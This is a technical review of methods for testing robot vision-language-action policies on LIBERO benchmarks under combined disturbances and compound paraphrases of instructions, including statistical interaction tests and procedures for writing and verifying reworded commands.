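Fei and colleagues test for interactions with a covariance calculated among successful trials. They take four conditions (no disturbance, each disturbance alone and both together) and ask what share of all successes comes from each. If *q*₁₁ is the share that comes from the combined condition, and the other shares are labelled in the same way, the covariance is:

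$$\text{Cov} = q_{11} - (q_{10} + q_{11})(q_{01} + q_{11})$$

The four shares sum to 1, so multiplying the first *q*₁₁ by that sum changes nothing. After expanding the brackets, most of the terms cancel:

$$\text{Cov} = q_{11}q_{00} - q_{10}q_{01}$$

Each share is that condition's success rate divided by the sum of the four rates, provided that every condition carries equal weight. This gives:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01}}{(p_{00} + p_{10} + p_{01} + p_{11})^2}$$

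The denominator is always positive, so the covariance is negative exactly when *p*₁₁ is below *p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁ / *p*₀₀. This is the same condition as the proportional rule.

This result requires a balanced design, which LIBERO-Plus has. Fei and colleagues calculate the shares from success rates instead of raw counts, which gives the conditions equal weight. They also ran 2,000 trials per condition. Recalculating their test statistic for a moved camera combined with a changed starting pose gives the published value of 6.76 if the undisturbed condition also had 2,000 trials.

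Using the method with raw counts from an unbalanced benchmark will give a misleading answer. If a policy succeeded on every instruction in LIBERO-Para, the covariance among its successes would still be negative, because 2,963 combined rewordings × 10 originals is much smaller than 870 action rewordings × 259 object rewordings.

Fei and colleagues interpret a negative covariance as difficulty beyond the independent effects of the two disturbances. The camera and starting-pose pair shows how much this interpretation depends on the scale. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% undisturbed, 57.3% with the camera moved, 39.1% with a new starting pose and 19.05% with both. The combined score is below the 23.1% that the proportional rule predicts, so the covariance is negative. But it is above the −0.7% that the additive rule predicts and the 2.5% that the log-odds rule predicts.

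The size of the covariance is also hard to interpret, since the four-point shortfall in this example becomes −0.009. The covariance also leaves out the number of failed trials, so the accompanying chi-square test is too likely to miss an interaction when success rates are high. For changes in object layout and lighting, Fei and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.27, which suggests no clear interaction. If the trials are independent, testing the ratio *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ / (*p*₁₀*p*₀₁) directly on the same results, with the failures included, gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

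### Running every setting under every condition

Averages don't show which trials fail, so Sawada and Kasahara (2026) use a paired design in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*. They run the same task from the same starting arrangement under each disturbance alone, then with exactly the same disturbances combined.

For wording, a *setting* would be one task, one starting arrangement and one choice of words for each change. The robot would start from the same arrangement four times, with a different instruction each time: "Turn on the stove", "Switch on the stove", "Turn on the cooktop" and "Switch on the cooktop". The combined instruction must reuse the words from the single tests. If it said "Activate the hob" instead, a harder verb or noun might cause a failure.

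| Both single tests passed? | Combined test | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | The setting survives everything |
| Yes | Failure | Compound-only failure |
| No | Failure | A single test had already exposed a problem |
| No | Success | Compensated success |

Sawada and Kasahara call compound-only failures "emergent failures". They compare the combined success rate with the share of settings that pass every single test, which they call the conjunction. The difference between the two has a simple breakdown:

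$$p_{11} - \text{conjunction} = \text{compensated successes} - \text{compound-only failures}$$

where both terms on the right are shares of all settings. The two can cancel, so it is important to report them separately. In one of the paired study's conditions, 13.5% of settings were compound-only failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The averages differed by a quarter of a point, while more than a quarter of the settings had changed outcome.

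Chance complicates this comparison for policies that choose actions partly at random, including π0.5. If two rewordings are harmless and a policy fails at random in 10% of trials, it passes both single tests in 81% of settings but passes the combined test in 90%, because passing both single tests takes two successful runs and passing the combined test takes only one. About 8% of settings would count as compound-only failures and 17% as compensated successes, even though the wording had no effect.

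Sawada and Kasahara repeated their evaluation of three such policies with a different random seed, and the share of compound-only failures changed by at most 2.25 points. The measurement is therefore stable, but chance alone would also produce a stable share. A better control is to run the original instruction three times per setting, treat two runs as the "single tests" and the third as the "combination", and count the apparent compound-only failures. Chance is a much smaller problem for a policy like OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't sample its actions.

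Sawada and Kasahara also compare the conjunction with the product of the single success rates, to see whether different disturbances cause failures in the same settings. Unlike the proportional rule, this product isn't corrected for the original success rate. A policy that fails 3.3% of undisturbed trials, as OpenVLA-OFT did, gets a product of about 82% over six tests even if all six disturbances are harmless. If the same few difficult starting positions caused the failures each time, the conjunction would be close to 97%. Some of the overlap in their results may therefore come from settings that were difficult to begin with.

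### What unpaired averages can still establish

Without pairing, the conjunction can vary widely. Suppose 72% of settings pass with a new noun and 65% pass with a hint. The failures might overlap as much as possible, in which case 65% of settings pass both tests. If they overlap as little as possible, the 28% and 35% that fail are different settings and only 37% pass both. If the failures are independent, the figure is 47%. The single success rates are the same in all three cases. In general:

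$$\max(0,\; p_{10} + p_{01} - 1) \;\le\; \text{conjunction} \;\le\; \min(p_{10},\, p_{01})$$

with the rates written as fractions.

If a policy never fails on the original instruction, and a combination fails only where a single change already fails, the additive rule corresponds to single-change failures that never coincide, the proportional rule to independent failures, and the weakest single rate to failures that coincide completely. A combined success rate below the additive prediction can't come from the single-change failures alone, however they overlap, so the combination must also fail in some cases where neither change does on its own.

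The hint example passes this stricter test even without assuming a perfect original rate. At least 37% of settings must pass both single tests, but only 30.4% pass the combined one, so at least about 7% pass both single tests but fail the combined one. The same calculation for π0.5, using the pooled estimates above, gives at least 19%, the highest minimum among the five policies in the table. These minimums include failures due to chance. The true share could also be higher, up to 66% in the hint example.

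Kim and colleagues may already have the data for a paired analysis. They made each combined instruction by merging an action rewording with an object rewording, each of which had passed a check. If the records link each combined instruction to its two sources, and the sources were also run alone, anyone with the trial results could count the cases where the robot failed on the combined instruction but succeeded on both sources.

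### When single tests overstate the loss

Predictions from single tests can also be too low, most obviously when both rewordings break the same tasks. Suppose a policy completes all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with the original wording, and a new verb and a new noun each make it fail the same three. It scores 70% on each single test. If the combination breaks no other tasks, the policy still scores 70%, although the additive rule predicts 40% and the proportional rule 49%.

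Averaging over tasks can mislead even when a rule is right for every task. Suppose that success stays at 100% on five tasks however the instruction is reworded, and that on five others each change alone lowers it from 100% to 40%. For those five, the proportional rule correctly predicts 16% for the combination. Averaged over all ten tasks, success is 70% in each single test and 58% for the combination. Applying the rule to the averages predicts 49%, so the combination appears nine points better than expected.

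The error can also go the other way. If one change affects only the first five tasks and the other affects only the last five, the single tests still average 70%, but the combination averages 40%. That is nine points worse than the proportional rule predicts, even though the changes don't interact in any task. Testers who use the proportional or log-odds rule should therefore calculate a prediction for each task and then average the predictions, if they have enough trials per task.

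A second rewording might also restore information that the first one removed. A policy that doesn't recognise "range" in "Turn on the range" might do better with "Turn on the range so that it heats up", because the extra clause suggests a stove. Testing the noun change alone would then overstate how much performance drops with the combined sentence. In a paired test, these cases would appear as compensated successes, where the policy fails with the new noun alone but succeeds with both changes. Repeated runs could show whether they were more than luck.

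## What tests that combine wording with other disturbances have found

Most evidence on combined disturbances comes from tests that change cameras, lighting and objects but not the instruction. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, changed up to 14 features of a scene at once, none of them linguistic. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances and deliberately left language out. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a rewording in five of its 20 combinations, and Sawada and Kasahara always combine a rewording with five other disturbances.

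| Study | Policies tested on combinations | Combinations | Language among the combined factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumacay and colleagues | 5 | All factors at once | No |
| Fei and colleagues | 1 | 15 pairs | No |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | 5 | 10 pairs and 10 triples | In 5 of 20 |
| Sawada and Kasahara | 6 | All six at once, at three severities | Always |

None of these studies tests two rewordings separately and then together, so they bear on compound paraphrases only by analogy.

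### Combinations without language

*THE COLOSSEUM* has 20 tasks in a different simulator, RLBench. The factors it varies include the colour, texture and size of objects, the lighting, the camera position, extra objects on the table, and friction. Changing a single factor typically lowered the success rate by 30% to 50% of its original level, and changing all of them together lowered it by at least 75%. The success rate of PerAct, a policy that works from a 3D grid of the scene, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%.

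This large fall doesn't require an interaction between the factors. PerAct's success rate would fall as far if each of 14 factors removed about 11% of the remaining successes. Part of the fall also reflects harder tasks. When Pumacay and colleagues trained PerAct with all the disturbances present, its success rate rose by only 21.1 points and remained below its original level.

The researchers also checked their simulations against physical robots, which is rare. For one task, sliding a block to a target, they compared results from simulated combinations with results from cluttered real scenes such as a workbench and a dining table. The results correlated well (*R*² of 0.75 for a combination of two factors and 0.83 for one of four). Simulated combinations may therefore be a reasonable guide to real ones, at least for visual changes, though one task and one policy provide only limited evidence.

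Fei and colleagues provide better evidence of interactions because they tested every pair of six disturbances, with 2,000 trials per pair. However, they tested only one model, OpenVLA-OFT, and they excluded language disturbances because they distrusted the seemingly mild performance losses these caused.

The table gives four of the 15 pairs, with predictions that assume an undisturbed success rate of 97.1%. All figures are percentages.

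| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Additive prediction | Proportional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background texture and camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 37.7 | 46.0 | 50.6 |
| Background texture and image noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 51.1 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Object layout and lighting | 71.8 | 82.1 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| Object layout and starting pose | 71.8 | 39.1 | 24.4 | 13.8 | 28.9 |

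All 15 pairs fell below the proportional prediction, by 3 to 13 points, but did better than the log-odds rule predicts. Seven also fell below the additive prediction, while the other eight lost no more than the sum of their separate losses. Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", which is a strong claim to base on one policy and such mixed results.

Testing a disturbance alone can understate how much it lowers performance when combined with another. A new background texture lowers performance by about 11 points when nothing else changes and by about 20 points when the camera has also moved. Added descriptors show the same pattern in LIBERO-Para.

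### Combinations with a paraphrase in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests its combinations on eight tasks, two from each LIBERO suite. The published percentages for most policies are consistent with 240 trials per combination, or 30 per task. The label "S" marks a disturbance present from the start, and "D" marks one that begins while the robot is moving. The two language disturbances are S21, a paraphrase of the instruction, and D20, a restatement of it partway through the task.

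The table shows success rates in percent for the five combinations that include language and four comparisons. Anchor-Align is a policy trained for robustness, and FastWAM, like Cosmos Policy, builds on a model that predicts how a scene will change.

| Combination | Language? | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered opening and insertion pose (S09), new object colour (S13) | No | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
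| Altered opening and insertion pose (S09), arm and gripper out of step (D13) | No | 12.5 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| The same two, plus new table texture (S22) | No | 12.5 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Degraded images (S19), paraphrase (S21) | Yes | 82.9 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 5.8 | 85.4 |
| The same two, plus faulty movement commands (D14) | Yes | 84.6 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 6.3 | 85.4 |
| Lookalike objects (S11), target moved mid-task (D01) | No | 7.9 | 56.3 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
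| The same two, plus paraphrase (S21) | Yes | 7.1 | 56.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 24.6 |
| Target dropped mid-task (D18), instruction restated (D20) | Yes | 0.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| New scene colours or contrast (S14), paraphrase (S21), target dropped (D18) | Yes | 0.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The first three rows, none of which involves language, are the benchmark's main evidence that robustness to single disturbances doesn't extend to combinations of them. Success rates are between 69.6% and 99.2% when the disturbances are applied one at a time, but between 9.2% and 12.9% when they are combined.

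Oddly, five very different policies all score close to 12.5% on these three combinations, which is exactly one task in eight. All three include the altered opening, and the scores are nearly the same whether it is combined with a timing fault or a new colour. Every policy still scores 75% or more when a new colour is combined with a new table texture and a lighting change.

The altered opening seems to make seven of the eight tasks nearly impossible when it is combined with any other disturbance. This could be a real interaction, or the combined scenes could have used a tighter opening than the single test did. The benchmark's human reviewers checked 1,648 disturbed scenes, but that total is close to 40 tasks times 42 single disturbances (1,680), so they probably didn't review the combinations. Success rates for each task, or a few videos, would help show which explanation is right.

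Other results also suggest that some disturbances had different effects in the combinations:

- OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 70.4% of trials with faulty movement commands alone. With degraded images and a paraphrase as well, it succeeded in 84.6%.
- It succeeded in 38.3% of trials when only the camera moved during the task, and in 81.3% when the scene also had lookalike objects and a new table texture.
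- An obstruction where the object should go lowered all five policies to between 15% and 21%. When the experiment also knocked the robot's joints out of position, they scored between 60% and 81%.

Extra disturbances seem unlikely to help this much. One possible explanation is that mid-task disturbances start only when the robot reaches a certain phase, and a second disturbance may keep the first from starting. Until someone checks this, comparisons between the single tests and the combinations in this benchmark are shaky. Comparing two combinations that differ by one disturbance is safer, although the extra disturbance could still interfere with the others.

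One such comparison isolates the effect of the paraphrase by adding it to lookalike objects and a moving target. The average success rate over the five policies went from 23.3% to 23.5%. Four of the policies already had low success rates, so most of the information comes from π0.5, which went from 56.3% to 56.7%. The 240 trials in each condition are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

Combining a paraphrase with degraded images seems to lower scores slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. Excluding FastWAM, which scores about 10% with degraded images alone, the policies score 4 to 9 points below the additive prediction. But combining two disturbances that don't involve language, a resized object and a new table texture, also gives scores 1 to 10 points below the additive prediction, so there is no sign that wording is responsible.

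The most alarming result comes from combining a restated instruction with a dropped target. π0.5 succeeds in 17.5% of trials with both, compared with about 65% when only the target drops, and the restatement alone leaves all five policies above 88%. The drop, or the way the benchmark combines it with other disturbances, is a more likely cause than the restatement. All six combinations that include the drop have very low scores, and four of them leave the instruction unchanged. For example, π0.5 scores 22.9% when the drop is combined with a moved receiving object instead of a restatement.

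### Why these rewordings may be too easy

When used alone, the paraphrase in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by 2.5 points and does not lower π0.5's. The same two models lost between 26 and 33 points on LIBERO-Para, excluding the expert-only π0.5. Combining a rewording that barely affects a policy with another disturbance is unlikely to reveal much about rewordings that affect it more.

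Part of the difference probably comes from averaging over all four LIBERO suites, since a robot can infer many of the tasks outside LIBERO-Goal from the scene. In Fei and colleagues' language tests for the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of trials with reworded LIBERO-Object instructions but 53.2% with reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions. Only a quarter of the tasks in LIBERO-Pro2.0's combinations and in Sawada and Kasahara's experiment come from LIBERO-Goal, so both averages would understate any interaction that depends on the robot needing the words.

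Some of the rewordings that Fei and colleagues count as a single language disturbance combine several changes. In one of their examples, "push the plate to the front of the stove" becomes an instruction to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". This replaces the verb and both nouns, and the new wording is also unnatural for a kitchen. Without tests of each replacement, a failure on this instruction couldn't be traced to any one change.

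### Six disturbances at once

Sawada and Kasahara's paired design avoids these doubts about matching. They took ten starting arrangements for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, which gave 400 settings. They changed the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, accuracy of the robot's movements and wording, first separately and then all together. The main experiment came to 62,400 trials, including three levels of severity and the undisturbed runs.

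The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the 400 settings. UniVLA and VLA-JEPA are two more VLAs. The last column is the combined success rate minus the share of settings that passed all six single tests.

| Policy | Severity | Compound-only failures | Compensated successes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA | Mild | 9.75 | 8.75 | −1.0 |
| UniVLA | Mild | 16.5 | 12.5 | −4.0 |
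| OpenVLA-OFT | Medium | 13.5 | 13.75 | +0.25 |
| π0.5 | Medium | 20.25 | 13.25 | −7.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | Medium | 22.75 | 11.75 | −11.0 |

The difference between combined success and the share of settings that passed every individual test was distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. It wasn't always negative; SmolVLA's was +5.5 points at medium severity. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment with a new random seed, SmolVLA's difference at that severity was no longer distinguishable from zero, and π0.5's shrank from −7 to −3 points.

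VLA-JEPA succeeded in 87% of trials with mild combined disturbances. Of its failures, 75% were compound-only, meaning that they occurred in settings where it had passed all six single tests. A high share was to be expected, because VLA-JEPA passed all six in 88% of settings. If the combined failures had been unrelated to the single-test results, about 88% of them would have been compound-only. VLA-JEPA failed the combined test in 11% of the settings where it had passed every single test and in 27% of those where it had failed at least one. The single tests therefore helped predict which settings would fail, although they missed most of the failures.

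The design can't isolate the effect of wording because it changes all six disturbances at once. A failure that appears only in the combined trial might depend on the paraphrase, or it might come from the camera and starting pose alone. Running the other five disturbances without the paraphrase would distinguish these cases. One policy in the study, MINERVA, receives a task number instead of a sentence, so the paraphrase can't affect it, but it differs from the other policies in too many ways to serve as that comparison.

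PredVLA, a tiny policy with 0.68 million parameters, completes 79.3% of undisturbed trials, but its success rate collapses when the instructions are paraphrased. When paraphrasing is combined with other disturbances, the rate is between 0% and 1.2%. Paraphrasing alone is enough to explain this result, and with so little success left, the experiment can't show whether the other disturbances interact with the wording.

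The language-only trials may be the most relevant part of this experiment for compound paraphrases, because their medium and strong rewordings combine more than one kind of change in a single instruction. Mild rewordings change vocabulary, medium ones also change local structure, and strong ones also change the frame of the sentence. In one strong rewording, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" becomes "find the salad dressing, pick it up, and then place it into the basket".

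Sawada and Kasahara released the outcome of every trial, so anyone can measure how success changes as these rewordings build up. The data can't show whether changes in vocabulary and structure interact, since no level pairs a new structure with the original vocabulary.

### What carries over to compound paraphrases

A change that looks mild alone can do more harm once something else has changed. The LIBERO-Para results already suggest that this applies to wording too.

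The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because a camera shift and a synonym affect different inputs. The robot uses the camera image to locate objects and the instruction to determine which task to do. In the failures that Fei and colleagues illustrate, a moved camera makes the policy misjudge the target's position. A synonym could instead make the robot reach accurately for the wrong object. The proportional rule would roughly hold if locating objects and determining the task were separate steps, but VLAs process images and words together, so the steps are only approximately separate.

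Two rewordings alter the same sentence, and both can make the task harder for the robot to recognise. They could therefore interact more strongly if each removes a clue that the other leaves in place, or cause a smaller combined loss than expected if both lead to the same failures.

The closest available comparison suggests that two rewordings interact more strongly than the pairs Fei and colleagues tested, at least when one rewording changes the action and the other replaces the noun. On LIBERO-Para, the version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal scores about 14 points below the proportional prediction for such compounds. The largest shortfall among Fei and colleagues' 15 pairs is 13 points, and the average is under 7. This comparison is only suggestive because the LIBERO-Para figure is an estimate and covers only LIBERO-Goal, while the other figures cover all four suites. No comparable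 figure exists for two changes to the action wording.

Wording might also interact with visual disturbances in a way that compound paraphrases can't reproduce. If a lookalike object makes an otherwise obvious task ambiguous, the robot needs the instruction to choose the right object, and a paraphrase that seemed harmless might cause a failure. LIBERO-Pro2.0 comes close to testing this when it adds a paraphrase to a scene with lookalike objects. It found no extra loss, but the paraphrase was nearly harmless on its own.

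## How to choose operations and write the combined instructions

A comparison between a compound paraphrase and its parts is reliable only if the sentences are well constructed. The tester has to choose the operations, work out which ones fit into one sentence, write each combination without changing anything else, and check that it still specifies the same task.

### Two lists of operations

LIBERO-Para takes its operations from two older classifications, neither of which was about robots. In *ETPC* (2018), Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó present one of them, the Extended Paraphrase Typology, which they built to analyse pairs of news sentences. It divides paraphrasing into "atomic" changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or turning an active sentence into a passive one. The typology has 27 entries, 25 of which can preserve meaning, although Kim and colleagues count 26 types.

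Kim and colleagues kept a type of rewording only if it suited direct commands, preserved the meaning, added no visual or spatial details and sounded natural. Most types failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Category | Kept for LIBERO-Para | Dropped | Main reasons for dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | None | Changes of inflection, modal verb or part of speech | "Bowls" asks for more than one bowl, and a new modal verb can shift the intent |
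| Lexicon | Common and contextual synonyms | Spelling, format, names | Misspellings are too small a change, and commands rarely contain names |
| Lexico-syntactic | None | Opposites, converses, swapping a word for a phrase | "Round container" is unnatural for "bowl" in a short command |
| Syntax | Coordination, subordination | Passives, negation, omissions | Passive commands sound odd, and omissions make short ones ambiguous |
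| Discourse | None | Punctuation, reported speech, sentence type | Some of these changes alter the force of the command |
| Other | Addition | Deletion, word order, general inference | Deletion often removes something essential |
| Extremes | None | Identical text, entailment, non-paraphrases | These aren't rewordings with the same meaning |

The other classification covers the ways people ask for things. In 1976, Susan Ervin-Tripp distinguished six forms of directive in American English. As Kim and colleagues summarise them, someone who wants a match can state a need ("I need a match"), give an order ("Gimme a match"), put the order inside a question ("Could you gimme a match?"), ask permission ("May I have a match?"), ask a question that leaves the request unstated ("Gotta match?") or drop a hint ("The matches are all gone"). Kim and colleagues used all of these except the plain order,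 which serves as the baseline because the original instructions already take that form.

Some of the exclusions are debatable. Kim and colleagues dropped changes of word order as unnatural in short commands, but "Turn the stove on" is ordinary English. Misspellings may also matter if people type commands to the robot or if it relies on imperfect speech recognition.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the excluded types also appear in the operations Kim and colleagues kept. "Could you turn on the stove?" adds a modal verb and turns a command into a question. "I need the stove turned on" contains a passive participle. "Cooking surface" replaces one word with a descriptive phrase. Whichever list testers pick, they should publish definitions that apply in the same way to single and combined rewordings.

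### How often people combine changes

People clearly do combine changes when they reword a sentence, but the available evidence doesn't show how often they do so when instructing robots.

Kovatchev and colleagues used their typology to label a corpus of 5,801 pairs of news sentences. In one pair, "magistrate" becomes "judge" and an active sentence becomes passive. *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (Wahle, Gipp and Ruas, 2023) lists how many times each label occurs in the corpus. If these counts cover all the pairs, the average is between 2.5 and 2.7 changes per pair, excluding the labels for identical text, entailment and non-paraphrases. The average is a range because the published total doesn't match the individual counts. It doesn't give the share of pairs with two or more changes, and it can count the same type twice in one pair.

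News sentences are also a poor model for robot commands. They are several times as long as "Turn on the stove", which leaves more room for changes. In the paraphrase pairs, 26% of the labels are additions and deletions, 25% are synonyms, and 0.2% are coordination. The published figures include no changes of sentence type, such as turning a command into a question. The corpus therefore can't show how often people combine an indirect request with a synonym, which is one of the combinations that matter most here.

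It also isn't clear which changes tend to occur together. *A Qualitative Evaluation Framework for Paraphrase Identification* (Kovatchev, Martí and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations below 0.1 between the individual types. This suggests that the changes occur nearly independently, but correlation can miss strong links involving rare types. If one change occurred in 1% of pairs and always accompanied another that occurred in half of them, their correlation would be only about 0.1.

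The closest evidence on robot commands comes from Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*. They asked crowdworkers to imagine giving a robot a task and to put a written command in their own words. Five people reworded each command, and experts removed rewordings that changed the meaning. The workers used many different synonyms, followed no fixed sentence pattern and often added polite words such as "please" and "could".

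Both of the human rewordings printed next to their originals are compounds. "Find an orange and move it to the sink" became "Can you find an orange and put it in the sink?", which changes a verb, a preposition and the form of the request. "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" became "move the bottle of wine to the top of the cabinet". The first rewording is close to a within-axis compound, which LIBERO-Para leaves out.

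Two examples chosen for illustration don't establish a rate, and Moskalenko and colleagues don't report how many operations each rewording contains. Labelling their sentences would show this. There may be up to 700, since the study used 40 LIBERO tasks and 100 commands for a household simulator. That rate might still be higher than in ordinary speech, because people told to rephrase a sentence they have just read will probably avoid its words. Showing people pictures of the scene before and after the task, and asking what they would tell the robot, would give a more natural sample.

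### Which operations fit together

Cross-axis compounds are easy to form because one operation changes the noun and the other changes the rest of the sentence. Two action operations can be harder to combine because both may have to change the same word, or one may remove a word that the other depends on.

| Action operations | Compatible? | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verb synonym and added adverb | Yes | Carefully switch on the stove |
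| Verb synonym and embedded command | Yes | Could you switch on the stove? |
| Coordination and subordination | Yes | Go to the stove and turn it on so that it becomes hot |
| Added adverb and coordination | Yes, if the adverb's place is fixed | Go to the stove and carefully turn it on |
| Common and contextual verb synonyms | No | Both replace the same verb |
| Hint and added adverb | No | "The stove is still off" has no command verb to modify |
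| Hint and verb synonym | No | There is no command verb to replace |
| Question and hint | No | The request can take only one of these forms |

There are exceptions. "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" has two verbs, so a tester could replace one with a common synonym and the other with a contextual one. A tester could also pair a question with a verb synonym by turning "Is the stove heating up?" into "Is the stove warming up?" However, the synonym here replaces "heating up", while the one in the single test replaced "turn on", so comparing the two tests would be meaningless.

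The order of the operations can change the instruction's meaning. Adding the adverb first gives "Carefully turn on the stove", and coordination then gives "Go to the stove and carefully turn it on". If coordination comes first and the tester puts the adverb at the front, the result is "Carefully go to the stove and turn it on", which asks for careful movement rather than careful handling of the knob. One workable convention is to change individual words first, then the sentence structure, then the form of the request, and to keep each adverb with the verb it modified in the single test.

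Many of the incompatible pairs involve questions and hints, which are the hardest action operations in LIBERO-Para. The remaining within-axis compounds will therefore tend to contain milder changes than the cross-axis ones, where a hint can combine with any noun. If within-axis compounds have higher success rates on average, this could be part of the reason.

### Four stages of writing and checking

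Kim and colleagues wrote LIBERO-Para with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled each stage under a separate prompt:

1. **Generator.** The model receives an original instruction and the guidelines for one operation. It must keep singulars and plurals, add no colours, sizes, materials or positions, and change only what the operation allows.
2. **Verifier.** The model removes rewordings that break the guidelines, change the task, sound unnatural or could refer to another object in the scene. It may accept "cupboard" for "cabinet" but must reject "dish", which could mean the plate or the bowl.
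3. **Merger.** The model receives the original instruction, a set of approved object rewordings and a set of approved action rewordings. It identifies the changes in each set and writes 5 to 10 sentences that contain both kinds.
4. **Second verifier.** The model rejects merged sentences in which only the noun or only the action wording has changed, or in which the changes don't follow the examples. It also repeats the checks on meaning and clarity.

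Kim and colleagues then reviewed the results by hand. This review matters because the same model wrote and judged the sentences, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes. One of the generator's guidelines even suggests "cup" as a synonym for "bowl", which causes little trouble in a scene without a cup but would name the wrong object in a kitchen that has one.

The merging stage is also too loose for a paired test, because the model is prompted to apply patterns from a list of examples and doesn't have to reuse the exact verb and noun from a given pair of single tests. The tester should instead give the model one action rewording and one object rewording, and require it to keep the words of both.

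Within-axis compounds, which combine two rewordings from the same axis, need further changes to the procedure. Merging works for LIBERO-Para because the two rewordings affect different parts of the sentence. "Switch on the stove" and "Could you turn on the stove?" both affect the command, so it is safer to apply the second operation to the output of the first. The final check must also change, because the current one would reject every sentence that keeps its original noun. It should confirm that the sentence contains each intended operation and no other changes.

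### Other ways to produce the sentences

The simplest alternative is one prompt that asks for the whole compound, such as a polite question with a new verb and an adverb. The result may sound more natural because the model writes the whole sentence at once, but the model may also skip an operation, add another, or choose a different verb from the one in the single-operation test. Kim and colleagues say that giving each prompt one task makes generation more reliable, but they don't report a comparison with a joint prompt.

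In 2023, Wahle and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't produce requested types of change well without extra training. Current models are far more capable, so this result may no longer hold. An easy check is to ask a person, or a different model, to list the changes without seeing the intended labels. Human labels aren't perfect either. When two linguists labelled the meaning-preserving changes in the news corpus, their agreement score was 0.86 out of 1 if the marked passages only had to overlap, and 0.68 if they had to match exactly.

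Fixed rules give the most control. A program can put a command into the frame "Could you … ?", add "carefully" before the verb and replace "stove" with "cooktop" everywhere, so the combined sentence contains exactly the same changes as the single tests. But rules produce a narrow range of language, and a policy might fail on one odd template even if it handles polite questions well in general. Hints are also hard to write with rules because they depend on what is true in the scene. A sensible compromise would be to use rules for synonyms, adverbs and embedded commands, and a language model with human review for questions and hints.

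Some human-written sentences are worth including whichever method a tester uses, because generated ones can be easier or harder. Moskalenko and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' rewordings with ones from the language model DeepSeek V3, given similar instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, π0 succeeded in 78.5% of trials with the human rewordings and 71.2% with the generated ones. In the household simulator, the policy LLARP succeeded in 83.7% with the human rewordings and 97.4% with the generated ones, so a test using only generated sentences would have missed most of the drop in success there.

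### When acceptable changes add up to an unclear request

Combined instructions need their own check, because a request can stay clear after either of two changes but become unclear after both. "Access the middle drawer" is a slightly stiff but clear way to ask a robot to open it, and "May I have the middle drawer opened?" is also clear. Combining the contextual verb with the permission form can produce "May I access the middle drawer?", which sounds like someone asking whether they may open it themselves, so a robot that stays still has arguably understood the question.

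This can happen across axes too. "Put the spread in the container" is vague about the objects but is clearly a command. "Is the cream cheese supposed to go in the bowl?" names the objects but only implies the request. One LIBERO-Para sentence, "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?", combines the vague names with the implied request, so a person might reasonably answer "Which container?" or just "Yes".

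Even a single operation can remove information that the robot needs. One example in the LIBERO-Para guidelines turns a command to put the bowl on the stove into "Is the bowl still sitting on the counter?", which omits the destination. Four of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks involve moving the bowl, each to a different place, so nobody could identify the right task from that question. The example comes from a prompt and may not be in the final benchmark, but a verifier has to catch rewordings like it.

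Additions also need care because they can change an instruction's meaning. In the news corpus, Kovatchev and colleagues found that additions and deletions made up 52% of the changes that made two sentences differ in meaning. Adding "gas" to "stove" makes the description false if the stove in the scene is electric. An adverb can also change the task in a way that the tester's success conditions don't cover. For example, a robot that turns the knob roughly would still pass a test that asks it to turn the knob "carefully" if the test only checks whether the knob was turned.

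The final sentence should be checked against the original instruction and the scene, not just the previous version, because changes in meaning could add up even if each edit passes a check against the version before it. For example, if each of three edits seemed fine to 95% of readers, and objections to each edit were independent, only about 86% of readers would accept all three.

### What the human check established

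Fifteen people judged whether each of 205 LIBERO-Para rewordings would lead to the same successful behaviour as the original instruction in the scene. Kim and colleagues report that a majority accepted 204 of the rewordings (99.5%), and at least 12 of the 15 people accepted 183 (89.3%). On average, 94% of the individual judgements were "yes". Agreement was 0.854 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and works well when nearly all answers are the same.

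The five indirect forms, which drew most of the disagreement, make up 47% of LIBERO-Para, so a random sample of 205 sentences would contain about 96 indirect requests. If all 22 sentences that failed the stricter standard were indirect, nearly a quarter of the indirect requests failed it. Evaluators should therefore report success rates for hints and questions with and without the disputed sentences.

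The check has two other weaknesses. The sample contains fewer than five sentences for each of the 43 types, too few to certify any particular combination. The judges also saw the original instruction next to the rewording, whereas the robot receives only the rewording. Someone who has just read "Turn on the stove" can easily see how "Is the range hot yet?" could mean the same thing.

A more demanding check would show people the scene and the rewording, then ask them to choose among the ten possible tasks, with "unclear" and "not a request" as extra options. This would test whether the sentence identifies the task and give a human success rate for each compound to compare with the robot's.

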